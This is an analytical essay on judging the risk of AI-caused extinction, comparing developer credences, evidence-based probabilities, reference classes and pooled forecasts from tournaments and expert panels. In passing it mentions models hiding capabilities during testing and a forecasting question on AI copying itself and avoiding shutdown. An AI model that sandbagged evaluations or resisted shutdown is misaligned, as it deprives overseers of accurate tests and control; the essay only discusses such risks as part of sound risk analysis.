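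A developer may also take such a risk more than once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance that humanity survived would fall below half after 35 releases. At 1% each, 11 releases would be enough to pass the 10% risk that Altman calls unacceptable. If a company intends to keep releasing models, a person therefore needs an estimate of the combined risk rather than the company's belief that its latest model is safe enough.

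### Careless and convenient beliefs

The vain driver shows a general problem with the proposal, which is that a developer could weaken everyone's complaint by being careless. Suppose that a company's safety tests would raise its credence from 1% to 30%. If it runs them and builds anyway, then under the proposal the person in the running example has lost 5 years and has a complaint. If it cancels the tests and builds, she has no complaint, because she has gained 9.5 years. A company that wanted to justify its project to everyone would therefore have a reason not to run the tests, even though they don't change what the system will do to her.

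Even a developer that checks for danger may sincerely hold a belief that has little evidence behind it. Häggström notes that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a model may hide its capabilities during testing. A developer who takes a reassuring result at face value could therefore be honest but badly wrong. In a later post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) replaces the taxi with a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator when the driver needs to stop. The driver may feel sure that the edge is miles away, but if he can't see it, his passengers learn nothing about their chances from his confidence.

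A defender can answer that only a reasonable credence counts, one the developer has formed carefully from good evidence. This answers the objection by giving up the proposal that the developer's own credence fixes the prospect. If two developers have the same evidence and only one has a reasonable credence, their evidence fixes the prospect, along with any duty they had to gather more.

Self-interest makes carelessness more likely. Suppose that success would give the head of a company the equivalent of 40 good years and an ordinary person 10, and that both would lose 40 in an extinction. Building is good for him if the probability of extinction is below 50%, but for her only if it is below 20%. Because he would die too, he has a strong reason to avoid a near-certain catastrophe. Between 20% and 50%, he would like to go ahead but can justify it to her only by believing a lower number. He may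 sincerely find the arguments that building is safe more convincing than he would if he worked elsewhere. Häggström mentions a "we can handle it" culture as one reason the companies carry on.

Public statements don't clearly show how strong this bias is. Altman says he would apologize to OpenAI's investors and decide against their interests if safety required it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's warnings as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. If they are right, the company has an incentive to sound worried.

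Optimists would also dominate if nobody were biased. Imagine five companies that have the same evidence and reach credences of 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 90%. Their average is 35%, well above the break-even point. If each company applies the test with its own credence, the first two may build and the other three may not. Since any one of them can cause an extinction, the most optimistic company's decision determines whether people are put at risk, however unusual its view.

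### One project, opposite verdicts

The first and last of those companies have the same plans, safeguards and test results, so whichever of them were the only one able to build would do exactly the same thing to the person in the running example. But the first company's credence is 5%, so building gives her 7.5 years and she has no complaint against it. The last company's credence is 90%, so building loses her 35 years and she has a very strong complaint.

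James's view that principles are relative to agents doesn't explain the difference, because he had in mind agents with different information, and these two companies have the same information. Building would also become permissible, without any change in the risk, if the second company sold its plans to the first or if its board replaced a pessimistic chief executive with an optimistic one.

It isn't clear whose credence counts as the company's. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, is his own, not Anthropic's. A board could vote on the question, or defer to its safety team or chief executive. If the developer's credence fixes people's prospects, that internal choice could decide whether people outside the company have grounds for complaint.

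### When only a high credence counts

A defender of the proposal might keep only the half that forbids a developer to build if she believes that the risk is high. A developer who believes that the risk is low would also have to show that the evidence supports a low figure. Each developer would therefore calculate people's prospects using her own credence or the evidential probability, whichever is higher. This explains why Amodei's 25% seems to count against him while a rival's 1% would not excuse the rival.

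The rule gives the right answer about the careless optimist because it uses the evidence. The developer's credence makes a difference only when she is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports 5% and she believes 90% for no good reason. On the evidence, building is worth 7.5 years to the person in the example, but the rule forbids it. If the developer doesn't build, the person could reasonably object to missing those years because of somebody else's unfounded fear.

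The gloomy developer is still open to criticism if she builds, because she does what she thinks will very probably kill everyone. That shows an appalling indifference to other people. Similarly, a host who puts sugar in a guest's tea, believing it is arsenic, shows that he is willing to poison the guest, even though the guest's prospect was fine. These are judgements about the agent, and they fit Parfit's belief-relative sense of "wrong" better than the question of whether the act was justifiable to the guest, given his prospect.

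The asymmetric reply therefore seems to confuse an act's permissibility with an agent's blameworthiness. Permissibility doesn't depend on the developer's credence, so a low credence doesn't make building permissible, though a high one makes her more blameworthy if she builds. A high credence can also bear on permissibility indirectly, because an insider's high estimate may be evidence that the risk is high. But then an insider's low estimate is evidence too, after a discount for bias.

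A contractualist might resist this separation by arguing that people can object to contempt as well as to a worse prospect, as they can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race. The guest would then have a complaint about the sugar, but of a different kind. An apology or the host's removal from the kitchen would answer it better than a ban on sugar.

### Recklessness and negligence

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, makes a similar distinction. A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not. In both cases her conduct must fall far below the legal standard. Under the Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, while a negligent one is the lesser offence of negligent homicide.

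Both definitions require an unjustifiable risk. The defendant's awareness determines how serious the offence is, but being unaware of a risk doesn't make it justifiable. English criminal law gives awareness even more weight. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had lit newspapers behind a shop and burned the shop down. They had not realised the fire might spread, and the court held that they could not be reckless about a risk they had not seen.

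Civil courts are less forgiving of honest mistakes. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), the defendant had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. A developer who sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when the evidence supports 30% is in the same position as that defendant.

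A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, as the evidence supports, and builds anyway looks reckless if the risk is unjustifiable. Häggström argues that the heads of the leading companies can't plead ignorance, since Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023. Knowing about a risk does not by itself make someone reckless, however. Surgeons know that their patients may die, and they operate when the alternative is worse. Amodei offers a defence of that kind when he says that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would be without the company. But his confidence that Anthropic's presence reduces the risk is not enough to show that it does.

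## The probability supported by the available evidence

In *Vaughan v Menlove*, the court judged the man with the haystack by what a prudent person would have done, although he said he had acted honestly. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, defends a moral version of that standard in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He thinks the risk that matters when one person endangers another is the one a reasonable person would see in the evidence. Applied to AI, this makes p the probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports, even if nobody at the company believes it.

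### Describing a risk to the person who bears it

In his 2018 Jotwell review of the book, Kenneth Simons explains why Oberdiek rejects the two usual accounts of probability. On the first, a probability is just the agent's belief, so nobody can fault an agent who ignores evidence of danger and believes the risk is low. On the second, a probability is a frequency, such as the share of drivers who die in crashes each year. An agent can be wrong about a frequency, but it is often unclear which one applies. The same person may be an American man, a smoker and an actor born in Indiana, and the frequency of car crash deaths may differ across those groups.

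Oberdiek answers that people must be able to justify their choice of description to one another, a view he calls "epistemic contractualism". Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, takes him to require a description justifiable both to the person who imposes the risk and to the person who bears it, which prevents the imposer from playing down the risk.

Oberdiek adds that we must give a risk its "gravest characterization". The owner of a West Virginia coal mine, for example, must consider the risk to miners, not the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. If a county has 10,000 residents, 500 of them miners, and five miners die underground each year, the yearly risk of dying in the mine is 1 in 2,000 for the average resident and 1 in 100 for the average miner. Simons asks whether the owner should also consider inattentive miners, who face a higher risk still. If 100 of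 the miners are inattentive and account for three of the five deaths, their risk is 3 in 100. But if the owner applied that figure to every miner, he would expect 15 deaths a year instead of five. The gravest description can't be right for everyone, so it seems better to use a narrower group's risk only when there is evidence that a person belongs to that group.

How an AI company describes its project also affects how risky it sounds. Releasing new software sounds negligibly risky, because hardly any software has killed anyone, while creating something more capable than people sounds much riskier. Oberdiek's rule would stop the company from leaving out the facts that make a catastrophe more likely. But the rule shouldn't commit the company to Yampolskiy's 99% merely because it is the highest estimate, since the evidence may not support it.

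Simons also worries that the rule forbids too much when people both impose and bear risks, as drivers do, and share the benefits widely. He thinks the rule has more force when the people at risk are pedestrians who never drive. The heads of AI companies would also die in an extinction, but most of the people they put at risk are more like the pedestrians, because they don't build AI.

Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, reaches a similar view of risk from a different starting point. He argues that facts and science alone can't settle how great a risk one person has imposed on another, because the size of the risk depends on what someone in the agent's position ought to have known and believed, which is partly a moral question. Oberdiek thinks a risk can itself be a harm, because it takes away safe options, as a trap on a path does even if nobody steps in it. Perry disagrees. An ex ante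 contractualist needn't take sides, since a worse prospect is enough for a complaint.

Rowe, who also doubts that risks are harms, describes a case in which the evidence and the facts diverge. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one live bullet, but it is a blank. On her evidence, pulling the trigger has a 1 in 6 chance of killing him. If Adam has 40 years to live, that is an expected loss of 6.7 years. He therefore has a strong complaint, although he is never in any physical danger. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, prefers to define the probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts. Such a reasoner would know that the bullet is a blank, so the probability would be zero.

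### Whose evidence

Beth, like the rescuer at the flooded mine, has to act without all the facts, so a standard meant to guide her has to use evidence that someone could have. That might be the developer's evidence, the public's, or what a reasonable inquiry would have found.

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* shows how much the first two probabilities can differ. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied seals for the booster rockets, had foreseen the fatal problem six months earlier. The day before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded and its crew of seven died.

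NASA's management said afterwards that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote an appendix to the official report, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For someone on board with 40 years left to live, the expected loss is about three and a half hours using the managers' figure and nearly five months using the engineers'. Both figures are for launches in general and don't account for freezing weather.

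AI companies are in a similar position, since they test their own models and largely decide which results to publish. Suppose the published evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, but a company's unpublished tests raise it to 30%. For the person in the running example, building is then worth 7.5 years on the public's evidence and −5 years on the company's. If the public's evidence fixed her prospect, the company could remove her complaint by hiding the results. So what the company knows has to count, even if no one else knows it. This also fits Kiesewetter's view, as described in Schmidt's review of one of his books, that people's reasons depend on their own evidence.

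Secrecy causes a different problem when the private evidence is reassuring. If the published evidence supports 30% and the company's unpublished tests bring the figure down to 5%, building may well be justifiable to her. But she can't know that, and a company with bad results could also claim that its tests were reassuring. Some results may be too dangerous to publish, for instance because they would help someone misuse the model. The company could still show them to an independent examiner, along with the results of any tests that went badly.

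If the standard counted only the evidence the company has, the company could still protect itself by cancelling its tests. The standard therefore has to include the evidence a reasonable inquiry would have found.

### The duty to investigate

Oberdiek holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate the relevant facts before they act, within the limits of what they can be expected to find out. In one of Simons's examples, somebody digs a ditch around another person, who has an 80% chance of falling in. The digger doesn't know that anyone is there, but would have found out by looking. The ditch endangers nobody according to the digger's evidence, but the person it surrounds has an obvious complaint.

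An ex ante contractualist can derive this duty from prospects alone. Suppose that the company's evidence now supports a 10% probability of extinction. Further tests have an 80% chance of bringing that down to 1% and a 20% chance of raising it to 46%. Building without the tests is worth 5 years to the person in the running example. If the company tests first and builds only after a good result, she has an 80% chance of gaining 9.5 years and a 20% chance of no change, which is worth

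0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.6 years

She therefore has a complaint of 2.6 years against building without testing, minus whatever she would lose from the delay. By the same calculation, the duty to test ends when she can expect to lose more from the delay of another round than she would gain from it. The calculation also assumes that the company would stop after a bad result, because the tests would not benefit her if it built regardless.

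This calculation doesn't require knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have found, which may be impossible to learn if the company never ran the tests. An outsider can still say that skipping them left the person 2.6 years worse off in expectation, just as a patient who doesn't know what a scan showed can object that the surgeon didn't look at it.

### Finding comparable cases

A company that ran every reasonable test would still have to turn the results into a probability. The usual method is to look at how often an event has happened in similar cases, which statisticians call the reference class. It is difficult to say which cases are similar enough, and Oberdiek cites this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, as the reason for rejecting frequencies as a standard.

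*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares how well different kinds of event can be matched with similar past events. A car insurer can count accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. The estimate might vary by, say, 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggests that a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent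 AI or lose control of it.

The choice of reference class can decide whether building is good for the person in the running example. One analyst might count past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and put p near zero. Another might count species that had to share their habitat with a more capable one, find that 40% of them died out (an invented figure), and put p at 40%. Building is worth about 10 years to the person on the first estimate and about −10 on the second. Neither class is obviously the right one. The first could not have included a human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it, and the second consists of animals that, unlike humans building AI, didn't design their competitors.

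Choosing a narrower reference class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and the class of AI systems that surpass people at everything is still empty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this problem is one of degree, since no class is clearly correct even for car accidents. That leaves open how narrowly the evidence about AI limits the probability of catastrophe.

### One probability or several

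Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. Pettigrew (2020) describes both positions in *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)*. The uniqueness thesis is that each body of evidence permits exactly one rational response. Permissivists think that some evidence permits several, so two people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences. Some permissivists also think that a single person may have more than one rational option.

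Many permissivists hold their view because nobody has found a convincing way to pick out the right credence when the evidence is very sparse or very complex. The evidence about AI catastrophe is arguably both, because no such catastrophe has happened and the relevant arguments, test results and expert opinions conflict.

The standard worry is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. In *Epistemic Permissiveness*, Roger White (2005) asks why someone who thinks her evidence permits either of two opposite beliefs should bother to weigh it. A pill that gave her one of them at random would apparently do just as well. If the evidence permitted estimates of both 5% and 40% for the probability of AI catastrophe, a developer could settle on 5% because she preferred it, and nobody could call her irrational.

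Pettigrew bases his argument for permissivism on attitudes to risk. One person may rationally accept a gamble that another refuses, and he thinks people may also differ in how much they are willing to risk inaccurate credences. In his example, someone's attitude to risk permits her to give three possible states of the world probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in any order, before she has any evidence. If one of those states is extinction and the other two both bring the usual 10 good years, she may start from a 20%, 30% or 50% chance of extinction. Building is then worth 0, −5 or −15 years to her. People with other attitudes may start from other probabilities, and people who start from different probabilities will usually still disagree after seeing the same evidence, unless it settles the question.

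This argument doesn't allow anyone to depart from a number that the evidence does single out. Suppose that the evidence supports 30%, and that a forecaster who reports x is penalised by (1 − x)² if the event happens and by x² if it does not. Her expected penalty is

0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x²

which is lowest at x = 30%, where it is 0.21. At x = 10% it is 0.25. Pettigrew accepts that accuracy would require her to match such a number, so his case depends on there being no uniquely rational starting point.

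If uniqueness is true, the person in the running example has exactly one prospect relative to any body of evidence, even if nobody can work it out. In that case, two companies that share all their evidence and arrive at 5% and 40% can't both have reasoned well. If permissivism is true, both may have. If so, building is worth 7.5 years to her on the 5% estimate and −10 years on the 40% estimate, and both estimates are rational. The company with the lower estimate then can't justify acting on it just by showing that it is reasonable, because the higher one is too. It needs a further reason, which it can't get from the evidence.

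This matters less when every probability the evidence supports gives the same verdict. If the evidence supports anything from 1% to 15%, building is good for her across the whole range. But if the younger person from the first section is also at risk, building passes the test only if the probability is below about 9.9%.

### The case against using forecasts in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is enough evidence to support even a useful range. Their argument against basing policy on forecasts of extinction has six main premises:

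1. Governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways: by past observations, by deduction from a reliable model, or by appeal to her own judgement.
3. Past observations don't help, because nothing comparable has happened.
4. Deduction doesn't help, because nobody has a reliable model of how AI and its governance will develop.
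5. Judgement doesn't help, because forecasts differ by orders of magnitude and no track record shows whose to trust.
6. The forecasts are probably too high.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the fourth premise by contrasting AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and a physical model lets them extrapolate to large, unobserved ones. Some forecasters have tried to model AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far shakier than the asteroid model, and the assumptions don't cover whether people would keep control of such a system.

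For the fifth premise, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one widely used scoring rule and a trillion under another, because the two forecasters differ only on rare events, and then by very little. If the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give is ε, the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, depending on the rule.

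That shows track records can't distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The difference hardly matters to the person in the running example, who gains 9.5 years at 1% and almost 10 at one in a million, though it would matter a lot to someone with as little to gain as the passengers in Häggström's taxi. The person in the example needs to know whether p is closer to 5% or 30%. A forecaster who confused those two would soon score badly if there were enough comparable events to test the forecasts against. The lack of comparable events is therefore a more serious objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe than the difficulty of distinguishing very small risks.

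The sixth premise is about bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor say less about errors that make estimates too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. A person assessing her prospects needs to correct for errors in both directions, including any wishful thinking by developers.

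The paper limits its conclusion to public policy and allows that forecasts may be useful to companies. A contractualist would find that exemption hard to defend. The paper's first premise has much in common with Scanlon's formula, which a contractualist applies to anyone who puts others at risk, not only to governments. If an estimate of 30% is too poorly supported to justify a ban, an estimate of 1% is too poorly supported to justify building. A defender of the exemption could answer that coercion by the state needs a special justification, but a company that exposes people to a risk of extinction also imposes something they can't refuse.

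A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how, if forecasts are this unreliable, the two can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

### Acting on rough numbers

Price answered a similar objection a year before their essay appeared, when he criticised a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He rejects the objection that this works for rockets, where engineers have real evidence for their probabilities, but not for AI. He thinks the difference is one of degree, because the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to extract imprecise and disputed probabilities from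 expert judgement. He thinks there is no alternative to using such probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice. If a company builds the AI without estimating the probability of catastrophe, the people at risk still face whatever prospect that gives them. But it doesn't follow that the evidence supports a particular number. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, cites the philosopher Hugh Mellor on this point. Forcing someone to choose betting odds will produce a number, but we would only be assuming that it measures a degree of belief they already had.

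Rough numbers can be enough for some decisions. Suppose that a precaution would halve the probability of extinction, p, but take a tenth of a year from the person in the running example. It reduces her expected loss by 25p years, so it improves her prospect whenever p is above 0.4%. People who put p at 1%, 10% or 50% can all agree that the company should take the precaution. This is close to the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although theirs would have to be worth having even if p were zero. Agreement on the precaution doesn't settle whether to build at all when the estimates fall on both sides of 20%.

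Price goes further and suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. An ex ante contractualist has no reason to adopt a fixed limit that ignores what people stand to gain. Price also considers the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were bad enough. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But this reply relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it can't be used against them without an independent reason to trust those estimates.

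### Rules of care instead of individual probabilities

Burri thinks the difficulty extends well beyond AI. She defines the probability of an event, given some evidence, as the credence a conscientious and statistically competent reasoner would have. This reasoner is similar to Oberdiek's reasonable person. She then argues that such a reasoner usually couldn't say how much risk one particular agent imposes, even in everyday life.

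Her main example is the owner of a good-natured pit bull called Faustus, who wants to know how likely a walk is to end in an accident. The owner finds national statistics and estimates the average risk at 0.00000137 per hour of walking. His own risk may be higher because Faustus belongs to a breed that people consider dangerous and lives in a crowded area, or lower because the owner is experienced and nearly always uses a leash.

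Burri says the owner has three options. He can look for more evidence, which could take an unreasonable amount of time if he did it for every risky thing he does. He can stay with the average, although he knows it leaves out things that matter. Or he can guess. In her example, he multiplies the average by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then divides by five for his experience and by two each for the dog's temperament and the leash. These adjustments cancel out, so he ends up with the number he started with. If the breed really multiplied the risk by a thousand, his estimate would be a hundred times too low.

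More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the data may not exist. Burri distinguishes this lack of data from the reference class problem. Her ideal reasoner may know exactly which factors matter and still be unable to say how much difference each makes. She thinks he would then decline to give a number, or even a suitably narrow range. If permissibility depended on that number, it would often be indeterminate whether someone may walk a dog, which she finds implausible.

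There are exceptions. Someone with long experience who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash along a quiet country lane can be confident that her risk is below average, because each of these factors lowers it. If the average risk is acceptable, so is hers, and she doesn't need an exact figure.

For familiar activities, Burri thinks people should follow society's rules of care, such as leash laws. Such rules are defensible if data about the whole society show that the total risk is low when people generally follow them, and if no other practical set of rules would keep the risk as low with less interference. Individuals can make exceptions that respect a rule's purpose. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip compulsory basic training with her new Labrador. An inexperienced owner, however, should not take on an aggressive dog that could easily overpower him, even if he always keeps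 it on a leash.

Her criticism applies at least as strongly to AI. A company trying to estimate p can list many relevant factors, such as how well its monitoring works or how easily its models might deceive it, without knowing how much any of them changes the probability of extinction. One part of her argument is weaker here, because a company with a large research budget can reasonably be asked to investigate much more than a dog owner can. It would also be less surprising if the present evidence left the morality of building advanced AI unsettled than if nobody could say whether dog walking is permissible.

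Her alternative is harder to apply to AI, and she offers it only for activities that already have defensible rules. Leash laws are based on records of many dog walks and some accidents. Regulators could require AI companies to run certain tests or to stop when they see specific warning signs, but they have no record of avoided extinctions to show that those rules are strict enough. A company that followed every rule could show that it had been careful, but the person in the running example would still not know whether p was above or below 20%.

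*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* suggests a different way to do without the missing numbers. It distinguishes risk as probability from risk that depends on what is normal. In the second sense, roughly, the risk of a harm depends on how far things would have to depart from their normal course for it to happen. That is easier to judge for a dog on a leash than for a machine more capable than the people who built it, because nobody has yet seen how such a machine normally behaves.

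## Combined estimates from experts and forecasters

Many informed people are willing to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, even though the evidence may not single out a number. A company could combine their estimates into one. No interested party would control the result, so a developer couldn't lower it much by being optimistic.

Pooling could also keep the most optimistic of the five equally informed companies from deciding for everyone. The three usual ways of combining their credences of 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 90% give 25%, 31% and 35%. All three results are above the 20% break-even point for the person in the running example, so none of the companies would build if they agreed to use a pooled estimate.

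The other attraction of combining estimates is accuracy, because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a tournament the institute ran, the median of participants' short-run forecasts was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation.

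### Three formulas

Suppose three people put the probability of extinction, if the company builds, at 0.1%, 5% and 90%. The median of their estimates is 5%, and the arithmetic mean is 31.7%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three estimates become odds of about 0.001, 0.053 and 9. Multiplying them gives about 0.00047, and the cube root of that is 0.078. Converting back to a probability gives

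0.078 / (1 + 0.078) ≈ 7.2%

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Expected change for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | +7.5 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | +6.4 years |
| Arithmetic mean | 31.7% | −5.85 years |

The choice of formula therefore decides whether building is good for her, although the three people's opinions are the same throughout.

The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that her expected change is linear in p. The three people would calculate it as +9.95, +7.5 and −35 years, which average −5.85 years, the same as the value at their mean probability of 31.7%. Someone who thought each of the three equally likely to have the right probability should therefore use the mean. But one high estimate can dominate it. If the most worried person lowered their estimate from 90% to 40%, the mean would fall to 15% and her expected change would become positive.

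With the geometric mean of odds, the company gets the same answer to new evidence whether it updates the old pooled figure or asks everyone again. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if building would end in extinction as it is otherwise. Everyone's odds double, so the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 31.7% gives 48%, while asking the three people again gives 35%. But the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic person said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would drop from 7.2% to 0.8%. If one person said exactly zero, it would be zero, whatever the others thought.

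Outliers have little effect on the median, which is often a virtue. But a median of 5% would stay the same if the most worried person had said 6% instead of 90%, and someone whose life is at stake could object that this difference ought to matter.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts in fields related to the risks and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. They competed in teams for money, with rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, in the hope that the two groups would learn from each other.

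Hadshar gives the AI figures below, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
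| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. If these were probabilities of extinction given that the company builds, the person in the running example would gain 8.5 years on the experts' estimate and 9.8 on the superforecasters'. The younger person from the first section has little to gain and 60 years to lose. She would lose about 0.8 years on the experts' estimate and gain about 0.8 on the superforecasters', so whether she has any complaint against building depends on which group the company asks.

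Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They find this hard to explain if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

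### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

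The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

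The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer to one of the top cruxes would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

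A disagreement like this makes the pooled figure depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. Suppose, to simplify, that all eleven sceptics had ended at 0.12% and all eleven concerned participants at 20%. The median would be about 10%. With one more sceptic it would be 0.12%, and with one more concerned participant it would be 20%, which is the break-even point in the running example.

### The 2026 panel

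The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. According to the panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the members are computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert estimate is 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one.

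These numbers are more useful for judging a person's prospects than a single overall probability because they compare two futures. The two probabilities differ by 8 percentage points. Ignoring the catastrophe's timing, that difference lowers the life expectancy of someone who would otherwise live 40 more years by about 0.3 years if the catastrophe kills one in ten people, and by 3.2 years if it kills everyone. Rapid progress would have to bring her benefits worth at least that much to improve her prospects. The institute's next survey is about those benefits.

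The speed of AI development may not explain the whole difference, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more conflict. Some forecasters kept their estimates low because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A company that opposes such rules can't fairly use those estimates to justify its actions.

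### The Delphi study

A Delphi study collects anonymous answers over several rounds and shows participants one another's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

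On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no further safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for that risk fell to 12%, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

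These percentages are far higher than the tournament's partly because "catastrophic" means much less here. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy would each qualify. Adding the percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, that combined chance would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if the same event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and think the risks are probably correlated.

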